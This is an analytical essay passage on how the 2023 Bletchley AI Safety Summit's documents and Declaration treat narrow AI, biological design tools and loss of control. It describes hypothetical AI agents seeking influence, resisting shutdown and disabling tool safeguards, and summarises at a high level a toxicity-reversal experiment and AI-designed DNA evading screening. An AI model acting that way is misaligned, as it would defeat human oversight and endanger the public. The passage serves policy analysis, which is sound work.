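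The condition about countermeasures separates the cases. Defenders who understand a worm can patch the hole it uses, and a program with only one method then has no other way to spread. A general agent could try something else, such as persuading an employee to let it back in or paying for computers elsewhere. Opponents who adapt will eventually close any single route, so a system needs many routes to keep its influence, and a system with many routes across different kinds of task is general. The government did not make this argument, but it wrote that agents might come to exceed human experts in several fields at once, and gave political strategy, weapons design and self-improvement as examples.

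Experts disagreed, and still disagree, about how likely loss of control is. The UK government reported that many considered it very unlikely and that some thought the subject a distraction from present harms, while others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, took the possibility seriously. The implied link between each risk and a kind of system doesn't depend on who is right. Influence-seeking needs a general system, if it happens at all, but handover does not, so only one of the two forms of loss of control is specific to general AI.

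### A general agent with a narrow tool

The Introduction's remark about narrow AI as "tools for general AI" raises a case that could fall under either risk. Suppose an agent built on a language model has access to a protein-design model and to an automated laboratory. The two models and the laboratory stay the same in each of these cases:

- A terrorist asks the agent for something harmful, and the agent passes the design work to the specialised model. This is misuse.
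- The agent has an unintended goal and uses the specialised model in pursuit of it, although nobody asked. This is loss of control.
- Somebody tells the agent to protect itself from being switched off, and it then uses its tools in ways that this person can't stop. This begins as misuse and ends as loss of control.

The discussion paper covers combinations of frontier AI and specialised systems mainly under misuse, where the UK government wrote that frontier AI can instruct specialised systems and make them "more accessible". These combinations also matter for loss of control. In the chapter on that risk, the government observed that frontier AI was confined "almost exclusively to the digital realm", so the most immediate dangers were that it would manipulate people or hack software. Frontier AI would be less confined to that realm if it could instruct a design tool connected to a laboratory.

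Narrow AI can therefore contribute to a loss of control without itself being out of control. The protein model in the example has no goals of its own and does the same work whoever uses it. Restricting who can use it may be enough to address misuse, but to address the risk from the agent, somebody also has to decide which tools an agent may use without a person's approval. The diagram cannot show that because it sorts systems one at a time.

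### The harms left to other forums

The focus that the UK government announced in September left out misinformation, bias and discrimination, and job losses from mass automation. The government wrote that it did not mean to minimise these harms. It explained that the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process were already working on other risks from AI, that individual countries had their own processes, and that Britain's white paper on AI regulation dealt with these harms. It argued that a small, two-day meeting should complement that work, not duplicate it. The Declaration divides the work in much the same way. In it, the countries called fairness, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important" and welcomed the efforts of existing forums to deal with them.

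This is a fair reason for keeping an agenda short. The government acknowledged that AI "both at the frontier and not" could cause the excluded harms, but excluding them removed far more narrow AI than frontier AI from the agenda. Typical narrow systems, such as the Gradient Institute's (2023) examples, read number plates or recommend purchases. They mostly do harm by invading privacy, making mistakes or treating people unfairly. They are of little use to a terrorist and can't seek influence. The remaining risk is handover, but the harm from handing decisions to such a system is usually bias, error or bad information, which the government had just left to be addressed elsewhere.

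Those harms were not clearly separate from loss of control. In the discussion paper, the UK government wrote that discrimination from a biased model "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. By that reasoning, a CV-screening tool that marks women down is as misaligned as the recommendation algorithms in the chapter on loss of control.

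False information was harder to place because the discussion paper treats it as a societal harm when it spreads by accident and as misuse when somebody spreads it on purpose. Somebody could misuse DALL·E 3, which the government classed as narrow, by making pictures to deceive voters. But the Introduction does not include disinformation among its examples of misuse, and the Declaration describes it as a risk that frontier systems may amplify, so both documents seem to leave out image generators.

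After these exclusions, a narrow system could get onto the September agenda in its own right only if it might help non-state actors do severe harm. The government's phrase "a small number of cases" probably reflects this restriction more than any count of dangerous systems.

By late October the government had relaxed the exclusion, but only for general models. In a press release, it promised discussions of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, all as risks from "the integration of frontier AI" into society, and one of the roundtables covered this subject. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that bias was a safety risk and rejected reports that the summit had excluded it. He described a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice when the user's words suggested a working-class background. Bias in an employer's screening tool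 could now be discussed at Bletchley if the tool was built on GPT-4, but a purpose-built tool that turned away the same applicants was still left to other forums.

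## AI for biology, the summit's one example of dangerous narrow AI

The government's diagram gave one example of dangerous narrow AI, models for bioengineering. In 2023 there was little public evidence to support that choice, mainly a chemistry experiment in which no chemicals were made and an argument about what biology models might be able to do later. By 2026 there was much more evidence. It makes the example look well chosen, but it also makes "narrow" a less useful word for the danger.

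### What biological design tools do

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each is a chain of amino acids, and the order of the amino acids largely determines the protein's shape and what it does. A biological design tool learns patterns from large collections of biological data, such as protein sequences. A researcher who wants a protein that binds to a particular target can use the tool to generate candidates, then make the promising ones in a laboratory and test them.

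Sandbrink, then at the University of Oxford, introduced the term in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He gave RFDiffusion, ProGen2 and Ankh as examples and contrasted them with large language models such as GPT-4.

| | Language model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, including scientific papers and discussion forums | Biological data, such as protein sequences |
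| Typical user in 2023 | Anyone who can type a question | A specialist in biology who is also comfortable with software |
| Output | Explanations, plans, instructions, code | Candidate designs for proteins or other biological agents |

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, describes the skills that many advanced biological tools require. Users often have to know which tool suits the task, work from a command line, write their own scripts and interpret technical output. Someone without training would get very little out of most of these tools.

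The methods differ less than the table suggests. ProGen2 and Ankh are themselves language models, trained on protein sequences. Their training data and the tasks they could do made them narrow in 2023, and both can change.

### Forty thousand molecules and no chemicals

The best-known experiment of the period used a drug-discovery model, the narrow system that Anderljung and colleagues had cited in July 2023. It began when the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss meeting on scientific trends that may be relevant to chemical and biological weapons, invited a small company called Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to discuss how people could misuse its technology. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at the company had not thought about this before.

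Their software proposes new molecules and scores them using other models, which predict how strongly a molecule will act on its target in the body and how toxic it will be. For a medicine, the software rewards strong action and penalises toxicity. The team changed the scoring to reward both.

The software generated its 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on the company's own server. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which were in the training data, and many of the other molecules were new. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina recalled that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

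The team didn't make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could, and it knew the toxicity of the new ones only from its own models' predictions. The reappearance of VX suggests that those predictions had some validity, but it wouldn't help a poisoner, since VX has been known for decades. von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected to "the unreasonable spectre of AI coming up with chemical warfare agents" and remarked that the world had enough of them already. This is a good objection when applied to terrorists, because a group that cannot produce a known poison gains little from a list of new ones. The objection is weaker for governments that control chemicals by listing them, since a new molecule would not be on the list.

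Another weakness of the experiment as evidence about bioengineering is that it was about chemistry. The molecules were small and could not reproduce, whereas Sandbrink thought biological agents might be the greater risk precisely because some of them spread from person to person. But reversing a model's aim works only if the model can already predict the harmful property reasonably well. Urbina's team had models that predicted toxicity, but predicting how an organism causes disease is much harder. Two years after the summit was planned, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, still described biological models as limited in that respect.

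### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Sandbrink argues that few people can obtain dangerous biological agents without AI, and that even fewer could cause large-scale harm. Language models might give more people access to existing capabilities, while design tools might increase the worst harm that anyone could do. If both kinds of AI improve together, more people could cause that greater harm.

He expected language models to widen access by teaching, helping with plans, troubleshooting experiments and eventually running laboratory robots. His main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist made basic mistakes despite having a doctorate in virology, and a tutor might have caught some of them.

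The argument about the ceiling starts from a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that natural pathogens face a trade-off between spreading easily and being deadly. Design tools might let someone escape that trade-off. They might also make biological weapons more attractive to states by making their effects more predictable. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, partly because they could have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably in part because it could not be certain they would work.

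Biological design tools fit the summit's scope awkwardly. The Introduction confined misuse to non-state actors, whereas Sandbrink argued that design tools mostly strengthen sophisticated groups and governments. He thought a group like Aum Shinrikyo might release a designed pathogen, but called this "a low-probability scenario" because very few people want to do such a thing and the design work takes skill, time and money. He expected language models to lower those barriers. The danger from terrorists with design tools therefore depends largely on general AI, so the Introduction's description of narrow systems as "tools for general AI" is a better reason for including them than it first appears.

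### Laboratory skill and other objections

A biological design cannot harm anyone until someone makes it, and laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down or cannot put into words. Aum Shinrikyo failed at one of its projects even though it had the relevant protocols.

Sandbrink took this objection seriously and split tacit knowledge into types. An AI assistant could plausibly pass on small adjustments that experienced researchers know but never publish. It could also combine expertise that is normally spread across a team. It could help much less with muscle memory, such as the feel of handling a pipette, at least until robots take over that work. The objection applies especially to design tools, because their output always needs further work. Sandbrink thought this might change if the tools ever produced designs reliable enough to use without testing.

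The evidence on language models was not much better. In a one-hour exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots to gather information about potential pandemic pathogens and how to obtain them. No comparison group used an ordinary search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. Sandbrink described the risks he discussed as "still largely speculative" and wanted controlled studies before anyone drew firm conclusions.

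Experts have continued to disagree. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that general models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, has warned that some people overstate the threat and others fail to notice it.

The diagram's label was "narrow AI with dangerous capabilities", but in 2023 the dangerous capabilities of bioengineering models were mostly forecasts. This doesn't make it unreasonable to have discussed these models at Bletchley.

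### The discussion paper's passage

The UK government's discussion paper covered these tools in one paragraph, under the heading "Dual Use Science risks". It described their capabilities much as Sandbrink did, including that existing tools could design proteins with single, simple functions. It added that the tools could help engineer biological agents with combinations of desired properties. Its examples were RFDiffusion and AlphaFold2, although the paper had said at the start that it would not cover narrow systems such as AlphaFold.

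The government made three points about the tools, each with different implications for the summit's scope. First, general models could operate specialised ones, which repeated the Introduction's argument about tools. Second, many design tools were open source, which made safeguards difficult. This problem lies in the narrow tools themselves, so the makers of GPT-4 could not solve it by being careful with their own model. Third, frontier AI "may itself feature similar abilities" in future. If it did, a rule for frontier models would cover the new capability without a category for narrow AI, although the older open-source tools would still be in circulation.

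In this passage, the government was cautious about the size of the danger. It reported that experts disagreed on the question, that current systems had had limited impact on biological and chemical security, and that "significant barriers" remained for novel laboratory work. Studies had not yet controlled for web search, so it was also unclear whether frontier AI offered anything beyond it. The government's firmest warning was about existing weaknesses in biological and chemical supply chains, which AI could help someone exploit.

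### Counting the tools and scoring them

In September 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools. The index sorts these tools by risk, a step that the summit's diagram depended on but didn't include. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They scored each one on the capabilities it might offer for misuse and on its maturity and availability.

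RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to Zakaria, more than 60% of the Red tools were open source, or at least eight of the 13.

The researchers deliberately picked advanced tools, so the headline figure of 23% doesn't show that a quarter of all biological AI is dangerous. Even among these tools, about half raised no immediate concern. This supports the stricter reading of the diagram, in which "AI models for bioengineering" meant only the dangerous ones.

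The index also shows that "design" is too narrow a word. Some of the Red tools are a concern even if they don't design anything, because they predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade the immune system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recounts that researchers made the same kind of prediction during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The same function can therefore be both worrying and protective. Many specialists now prefer the broader term "AI-enabled biological tools", which Smith, Rose and colleagues define in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* as "narrow but highly capable AI tools trained on biological data". That definition clearly covers structure predictors like AlphaFold.

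The field has also grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a slightly lower count of 1,107 tools across 76 countries, and reports that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most of the 57 tools in the index were less than 18 months old when the researchers examined them, so many probably did not exist at the time of the Bletchley summit.

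### Designed genomes and evaded screening

In 2023 Sandbrink suggested that design tools might eventually produce whole organisms. Something close to this has since happened with viruses. Zakaria describes work in which researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses they then made in a laboratory killed *E. coli*.

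This is much stronger evidence than Urbina's list of molecules, because the researchers built what the model designed and it worked. But a bacteriophage does not infect people, so the result still falls short of the pathogens that worried Sandbrink. The limits that the National Academies described in predicting disease would matter much more for a virus that infects people. The researchers were also specialists with a laboratory, so the experiment is evidence of what experts can do with such a model, but very little evidence of whether it would help people without their training or equipment.

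Another of Sandbrink's predictions came true sooner. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders by comparing them with sequences from known dangerous agents, and he expected design tools to undermine that method. According to Zakaria, researchers at Microsoft later found that AI-generated sequences could get past the screening tools then in use while preserving harmful protein structures. A protein that keeps its structure may still lose its function, which Sandbrink had warned could be hard to preserve. The finding led to better detection methods, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded tools can catch some of the disguised sequences. This may be the period's most useful result for policy, since it identified a specific, fixable weakness.

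Progress elsewhere has been less dramatic. In spring 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that publishes regular surveys of AI and biology, reported "steady, incremental progress" across biological tools.

### Uneven safeguards

General and specialised systems have diverged most clearly in their safeguards. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies added safeguards to new general models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which grew out of the Bletchley summit, says safeguards for specialised biological and chemical tools tend to lag behind.

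NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* groups the options for safeguarding specialised tools into technical protections inside the tool and managed access, which gives different users different levels of access. Some developers have left data about pathogens out of training. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many of these measures lack thorough testing, and that users can remove some of them from models whose weights are public. It also raises the unresolved question of whether governments should restrict open biological tools or support them for their benefits.

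The same report cites controlled studies and new benchmarks suggesting that AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. Researchers have not settled whether the help goes mainly to novices or to people who already have expertise. Most evaluations test one tool at a time, so nobody knows whether they overstate or understate the risk from several systems working together.

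### Whether the line has held

That last gap matters because the systems increasingly work together. The Frontier Model Forum reports that agents built on language models can already begin to choose and operate several biological tools, and it expects them to coordinate longer workflows in the near future. Such agents remove much of the difference in users that the 2023 distinction relied on.

Agents may also make it harder to control the narrow tools separately. The Forum suggests that agents could rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, restore abilities that a developer had removed, or help a non-expert assemble a new specialised tool. Early experiments indicate that agents may ignore or disable a tool's safeguards. Much of the brief is about what agents "may" do, and the tests behind it are recent. But if the brief is even partly right, keeping a dangerous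 tool from people who would misuse it will also require some control over the agents that could reproduce it.

Sandbrink's distinction between language models and design tools has weakened too. The Forum thinks frontier systems could both lower the barriers for novices and extend what experts can do, whereas he attributed the second effect mainly to design tools. He had foreseen this, writing that language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. One of the Forum's examples lends this some support. In 2025 a model from Google's Gemma family, which consists mostly of general language models, helped to generate a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave. Evo 2, by contrast, is a model trained on genomes, which can predict the effects of genetic variation and support design on the scale of a genome. It is as hard to classify as Ankh, since it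 is broad within biology but can't do general language tasks.

Zakaria concludes that the boundaries between design tools, biology foundation models and general AI are "blurring", and that people who rely on fixed categories will miss the risks that arise where these systems overlap. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sees the risk in the combination of frontier models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing.

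The line between frontier models and biological tools has been a better guide to who builds these systems and how governments might regulate them. A handful of companies make frontier models, at enormous cost. Many biological tools need only modest computing power and open data, and their developers are scattered across dozens of countries. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that reporting rules based on computing power may miss the riskiest tools, because nobody knows how well computing power predicts danger in biology. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, accordingly propose a British regulator for the most advanced AI and list defences against biological design tools separately.

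So a government has good reason to keep two sets of policies, as long as it does not assume that the dangers are also separate. Some defences do not depend on this distinction. In 2023 Sandbrink recommended mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because anyone turning a digital design into a physical agent needs that material. A company can screen its orders without knowing whether a chatbot, a protein model or a person produced the sequence.

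## How the Declaration's sentence on narrow AI was drafted and what it covers

The Declaration mentions narrow AI only once, partway through a long sentence about the frontier of AI. The countries at Bletchley kept much of the Introduction's wording, but their changes affect which narrow systems the Declaration covers and what responsibilities their developers have.

### From the October draft to the final text

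According to the UK government, the prime minister's representatives, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began discussions with countries and leading AI developers in early September. Black was the experienced negotiator. The Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black* lists his government roles as including G7 and G20 "sherpa" (the official who prepares a leader's summits), deputy national security adviser and senior Brexit negotiator. Clifford, who had co-founded a start-up incubator, recalled in Schneider's *Matt Clifford*, a later interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that he worked on the summit for only ten weeks before a two-week handover.

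A draft communiqué existed by 16 October, and attendees received it before the summit. Three days later, Bloomberg's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted several passages from it. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, printed some of the same passages but credited Bloomberg, so its article isn't an independent check. The whole draft does not seem to be public, so a phrase missing from the quoted passages may have been elsewhere in it.

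Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, and on the EU's side they seem to have done so. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023) has that date and includes the words "Final version of the communiqué" in its full title. Two days later, the member states' ambassadors agreed to vote in writing. The Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the negotiations and endorse the communiqué* (2023) gave governments until 5 p.m. on 30 October to answer yes or no. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023), all of them voted in favour and approved the text as a non-binding instrument.

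The Council restricted circulation of the 25 October text, so outsiders cannot compare it with the Declaration. But a yes-or-no vote leaves little room for redrafting, so the wording on narrow AI probably changed between 16 and 25 October. By then, the British government was already close to a final version, according to a person familiar with the matter who had spoken to Milligan and Deutsch.

It is unclear why the wording changed. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the European Commission, the EU's executive, was pushing for a process for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, which was already one of the summit's five objectives. They reported that it also wanted the agreed approach to fit its own AI legislation, including a focus on cyber-attacks and on loss of control of advanced systems. Neither aim is specifically about narrow AI, and a wish to match EU law could explain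 almost any change of wording, so it is weak evidence for why this one was made.

Clifford later described the diplomacy in general, telling Schneider that the summit had a global layer, which the British had always expected to be "thin", and a thicker one among Western countries. The Declaration belonged to the thin layer. One would expect a thin agreement among 28 countries to be vague, but this doesn't explain why the countries replaced one vague phrase about narrow AI with another.

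Neither Clifford nor Black appears to have explained the change in public, and there is no good evidence of who asked for it.

### The three versions compared

The table sets the Introduction beside the reported passages of the October draft and the Declaration as the UK government published it.

| | Introduction, 25 September | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the risks arise | "at the 'frontier' of general purpose AI" | "at the 'frontier' of general-purpose AI" | "at the 'frontier' of AI" |
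| Which narrow AI | "in some cases specific narrow AI" | "in some cases specific narrow AI" | "relevant specific narrow AI" |
| What the narrow AI could do | "can hold potentially dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit dangerous capabilities" | "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" |
| Position of narrow AI | Beside the frontier | Beside the frontier | Apparently inside the definition of the frontier |
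| Comparison with the most advanced models | In a separate sentence, about general-purpose models only | Not in the reported passages | In the same sentence, just after narrow AI |
| Loss of control | "advanced systems that we would seek to be aligned" | AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The October draft followed the Introduction closely on narrow AI, and nearly all the important changes came after it.

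"In some cases" meant that narrow AI is sometimes dangerous, and implied that it is not often so. "Relevant" sets a condition without indicating how often narrow AI is dangerous. The countries did not specify what a system has to be relevant to, so the phrase could cover a few systems or thousands.

The change from "dangerous capabilities" to "capabilities that cause harm" looks like a decision about narrow AI, but it probably wasn't. The word "dangerous" occurs in four of the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted, and only one of them is about narrow AI. All four passages have counterparts in the Declaration, and the word is gone from every one:

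- The "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models became their "most significant capabilities".
- Frontier capabilities that were "potentially dangerous" became systems that are "potentially harmful".
- The capabilities that developers should monitor also went from "potentially dangerous" to "potentially harmful".
- Narrow AI's "dangerous capabilities" became "capabilities that cause harm".

The word "dangerous" does not appear in the Declaration. The countries softened other words too. They changed the draft's statement that AI "must" be human-centric and safe to "should", and its "clear" evaluation metrics to "appropriate" ones. They kept the warning of catastrophic harm, so they had not decided that the risks were small. It seems likely that somebody disliked the word "dangerous" and the drafters replaced it throughout without thinking much about how the new phrase would affect the scope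 of narrow AI.

The new phrase has no threshold of severity. A capability can "cause harm" that is minor, whereas people normally use "dangerous" for things that could do serious damage. The sentence is about risks, so the countries almost certainly meant to include capabilities that have not yet hurt anyone, such as those of a molecule-design tool that nobody has misused. A very strict reading of the new phrase would exclude these capabilities, even though they can already be dangerous.

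The change in where narrow AI appears matters more. In the October text, risks arose at the frontier of general-purpose AI and also, in some cases, in narrow AI, which made narrow AI a separate source of risk from the frontier. In the Declaration, the countries removed "general-purpose" from the phrase about the frontier and added a definition that begins "understood as being". Narrow AI appears in the middle of that definition, so the natural reading is that the frontier includes some narrow systems.

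Another possible reading connects the words about narrow AI, which stand between dashes, to the opening of the sentence, so that risks arise at the frontier and also in certain narrow systems. This reading is less natural, but it would preserve the October meaning and agrees better with the UK's other documents. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the UK government's discussion paper of late October, defines "frontier AI" "for the purposes of the Summit" as general-purpose models and doesn't mention narrow AI in the definition.

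The countries also rewrote the passage on control. The draft described AI systems trying to gain influence and reduce human control, which seems to require a general system, as explained above. The Declaration refers only to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and a narrow system can easily do something its makers did not intend. The change therefore makes it easier to connect narrow AI with loss of control, although nothing suggests that the countries intended this.

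The British government had not abandoned the idea of AI systems that seek influence. It devoted part of the discussion paper to it, and in the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) it again reported that some people expect future AI agents to be able to "actively reduce human control and increase their own influence". China might seem a likely objector, but Clifford's recollections do not support this. He told Schneider that the talks in Beijing had been much more like "pushing on an open door" than he had expected, and that the Beijing Academy of AI's presentation on risk had included autonomous replication. (An academy's researchers do not negotiate for the Chinese government, so this is only weak evidence.)

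### Does narrow AI have to match the best?

The Declaration's sentence is easier to follow in pieces:

1. Particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI.
2. The frontier consists of highly capable general-purpose models, including foundation models, that could perform a wide variety of tasks.
3. Between two dashes, the countries added relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm.
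4. After the second dash comes a comparison: "which match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models".

The sentence is unclear about which systems must match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On the *general-only reading*, this condition applies only to general-purpose models, and a narrow system counts if it is relevant and could cause harm. On the *shared reading*, narrow systems must also meet the condition.

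The punctuation favours the general-only reading, because what follows the second of a pair of dashes normally continues from what came before the first. Without the phrase about narrow AI, the sentence nearly matches the Introduction's definition of frontier AI, in which the UK government applied the comparison to general-purpose models. The drafters seem to have inserted the October phrase about narrow AI into the middle of that definition. This is a guess, but it would explain why such an awkward sentence stayed in the final text.

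The word order favours the shared reading. The drafters put the comparison after narrow AI, where many readers will apply it to everything in the list, although they could have put it before the first dash, next to the general-purpose models. The word "frontier" also supports this reading, since it ordinarily means the leading edge of something. An outdated narrow tool would not normally fit that description, however harmful it is.

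The verb "match" is plural, so its subject cannot easily be "narrow AI" alone, but it could be either the general-purpose models alone or the models and the narrow AI together.

For example, suppose a research group released a molecule-design tool in 2020 that can propose highly toxic compounds, some of which a competent chemist could make. By November 2023, the tool is still dangerous, but it is no longer state of the art because several newer tools do the same job better.

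On the general-only reading, the Declaration covers the tool regardless of its age, because the tool only has to be relevant and have capabilities that could cause harm. The Introduction and the October draft would also cover it.

On the shared reading, whether the Declaration covers the old molecule-design tool depends on which models count as "today's most advanced". If they are the best molecule-design tools, the old one falls short and isn't covered. This is a strange result for a text about safety, because a tool good enough to help a poisoner is no safer once a better one is released.

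The shared reading makes sense only if narrow tools are compared with other tools in the same field. If they are compared with general models like GPT-4 on the tool's own task, the old tool might well pass in 2023, because it was built for that task and GPT-4 was not. Almost any competent specialist tool could pass on that basis. Even an old chess engine would beat GPT-4 at chess, so the comparison would exclude hardly anything. The tool could also stop passing later just because general models had become better at chemistry. If the comparison is with everything GPT-4 can do, from translation to coding, no narrow system could ever pass, and the countries would have had no reason to mention narrow AI.

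That version would reverse the imbalance in the Introduction's diagram, which included narrow systems if they were dangerous and general ones if they were among the best. A narrow system would now have to meet both conditions, while a general model would still only have to be among the best.

The general-only reading is a slightly better interpretation of the Declaration's text. It follows the punctuation and the history of the words, and it avoids excluding a dangerous tool because of its age. The main evidence for the other reading comes from a document the British government published three months later.

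### The UK's definition of February 2024

In February 2024 the government responded to a consultation on how Britain should regulate AI. In that response, it distinguished three types of AI system: highly capable general-purpose AI, highly capable narrow AI, and AI agents. It defined the first two in parallel:

| | Highly capable general-purpose AI | Highly capable narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Foundation model | Foundation model |
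| Tasks | A wide variety | A narrow set, normally within one field such as biology |
| Comparison | Matches or exceeds today's most advanced models | Matches or exceeds today's most advanced models |
| Typical ability | From novice to expert, with some superhuman performance | Superhuman in its narrow tasks or field |

This supports the shared reading, because the government applied its comparison for frontier AI to narrow systems in almost the same words. Its officials evidently thought that a narrow model could "match or exceed" the most advanced models, so the shared reading rests on more than grammar. The older molecule-design tool would not count as highly capable narrow AI if the comparison is with the best tools in its field.

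Like the Declaration, the definition does not specify which advanced models a narrow system should be compared with. The remark about superhuman abilities helps a little, because it suggests that officials were thinking of performance within one field, where a system can also be compared with people, and not of a narrow model that could rival GPT-4 at everything.

The response also adds a restriction that highly capable narrow AI must be a foundation model, which the UK government still defines as a model that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A large protein model could qualify, if adaptation to many tasks within biology is wide enough. A small program built only to predict toxicity probably could not, even if it were the best of its kind. But elsewhere in the response, the government illustrated the risks from more powerful AI with a drug-discovery model that someone could misuse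 "to create harmful compounds". Depending on how it was built, such a model might not meet the response's own definition of highly capable narrow AI.

The definition does not include harm. The government brought it in later, when it wrote that highly capable narrow systems might need different interventions "if they present potentially dangerous capabilities". So by February 2024 the government was using "highly capable" for how a system ranks and "dangerous" for whether it could cause harm. This is clearer than the Declaration, which puts both ideas in one sentence and leaves it uncertain how they combine. The government also brought back the word "dangerous", which the countries had removed in October.

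The response is limited evidence of what the Declaration means. One government wrote it for domestic regulation, without the other 27 countries or the EU, and didn't present its definition as an interpretation of the Declaration. When the government recalled how it had defined "frontier AI" for the summit, it gave the general-purpose definition and left out narrow AI. The response supports the shared reading on the comparison, but it also suggests that British officials did not think of narrow AI as part of the frontier.

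### Could the sentence cover a biased recruitment tool?

The CV-screening tool from the discussion of the diagram learned from the past decisions of a company that used to favour men, so qualified women now miss out on interviews. The Introduction plainly left this kind of case to other forums. The Declaration's phrase "capabilities that cause harm" makes it less obvious whether the Declaration covers it.

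Taken literally, the phrase covers the CV-sorting tool. The UK government later defined capabilities as the tasks or functions a system can perform and how well it performs them. Ranking job applicants is a task, and some applicants miss out on an interview because of it. A tool can cause harm by doing this task well, for example by accurately predicting whom a prejudiced manager would have hired. If a tool simply misreads CVs, its bias is a defect and not a capability. The question of whether such tools are covered would hardly have come up under the October wording, because few people would call sorting CVs a dangerous capability.

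The next sentence of the Declaration does not clearly exclude the tool either. It links the risks to intentional misuse or to control and "alignment with human intent". A biased shortlist is not what an employer who wanted a fair one intended, and the British government had described bias as a kind of alignment problem.

The word "specific" does little to exclude a CV-screening tool. It shows that the countries meant particular systems rather than narrow AI as a whole, but such a tool is a particular system. The comparison with the most advanced models is no more useful. If it applies to narrow AI as well as general-purpose models, it would exclude an outdated screening tool and include the market leader, regardless of how many people each one treats unfairly.

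The sentence's scope therefore depends almost entirely on the word "relevant". It most plausibly means relevant to the "particular safety risks" mentioned at the start of the sentence, and the surrounding text suggests what those are. In the published Declaration, the countries expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Unfair shortlists are not risks of that kind, though they are a serious matter for the people they exclude.

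The order of the paragraphs is even better evidence. The countries first acknowledged significant risks in areas of daily life such as employment, and dealt with fairness and bias there. They then turned to the "particular" risks at the frontier. If every biased recruitment tool counted as relevant narrow AI, they would have dealt with the same problem in two consecutive paragraphs, with a different approach in each.

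A sensible reading of the sentence therefore excludes the tool, which is covered only if one takes four words out of context. But the exclusion depends on the word "relevant", and the Declaration gives no test for it. A note at the end explains that "governments" and "countries" include international organisations, but not what "relevant" means. The Declaration also lets countries classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws. One government could treat recruitment software as relevant narrow AI and another could disagree, without either breaking the agreement. Writing "severe harm" instead of "harm" would have prevented most of this ambiguity.

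British officials continued to treat recruitment bias as a different kind of problem. The UK government's response of February 2024 includes a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, that buys a recruitment tool and then faces a discrimination claim. The tool's maker had built it on another company's foundation model, which had learned from biased employment data. The government used the example to ask who should be liable, since equality law tends to hold the employer at the end of the supply chain responsible. It did not describe the tool as highly capable or dangerous narrow AI.

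### Responsibilities for developers of narrow tools

The Declaration's later paragraphs set out what the countries intended to do and what they expected of developers. These paragraphs do not mention narrow AI again, and the only kind of AI they single out for special attention is "frontier AI". The Declaration therefore affects developers of narrow tools mainly if those tools count as frontier AI.

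In the Declaration's most important passage for developers, the countries affirmed that "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through safety testing and evaluations. The October draft had limited this responsibility to developers of "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" capabilities. In the Declaration, the words "in particular" introduce powerful and potentially harmful systems, so the responsibility applies to all frontier developers, with emphasis on those systems. Together with the new position of narrow AI, this change could extend the responsibility to developers whom the October draft would not have covered.

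The results for two kinds of harmful narrow tool are as follows:

| Reading | Older harmful tool | Harmful tool that leads its field |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI is part of the frontier, and the comparison is for general models only | Particularly strong responsibility | Particularly strong responsibility |
| Narrow AI is part of the frontier, and the comparison applies to it too | General expectations only | Particularly strong responsibility |
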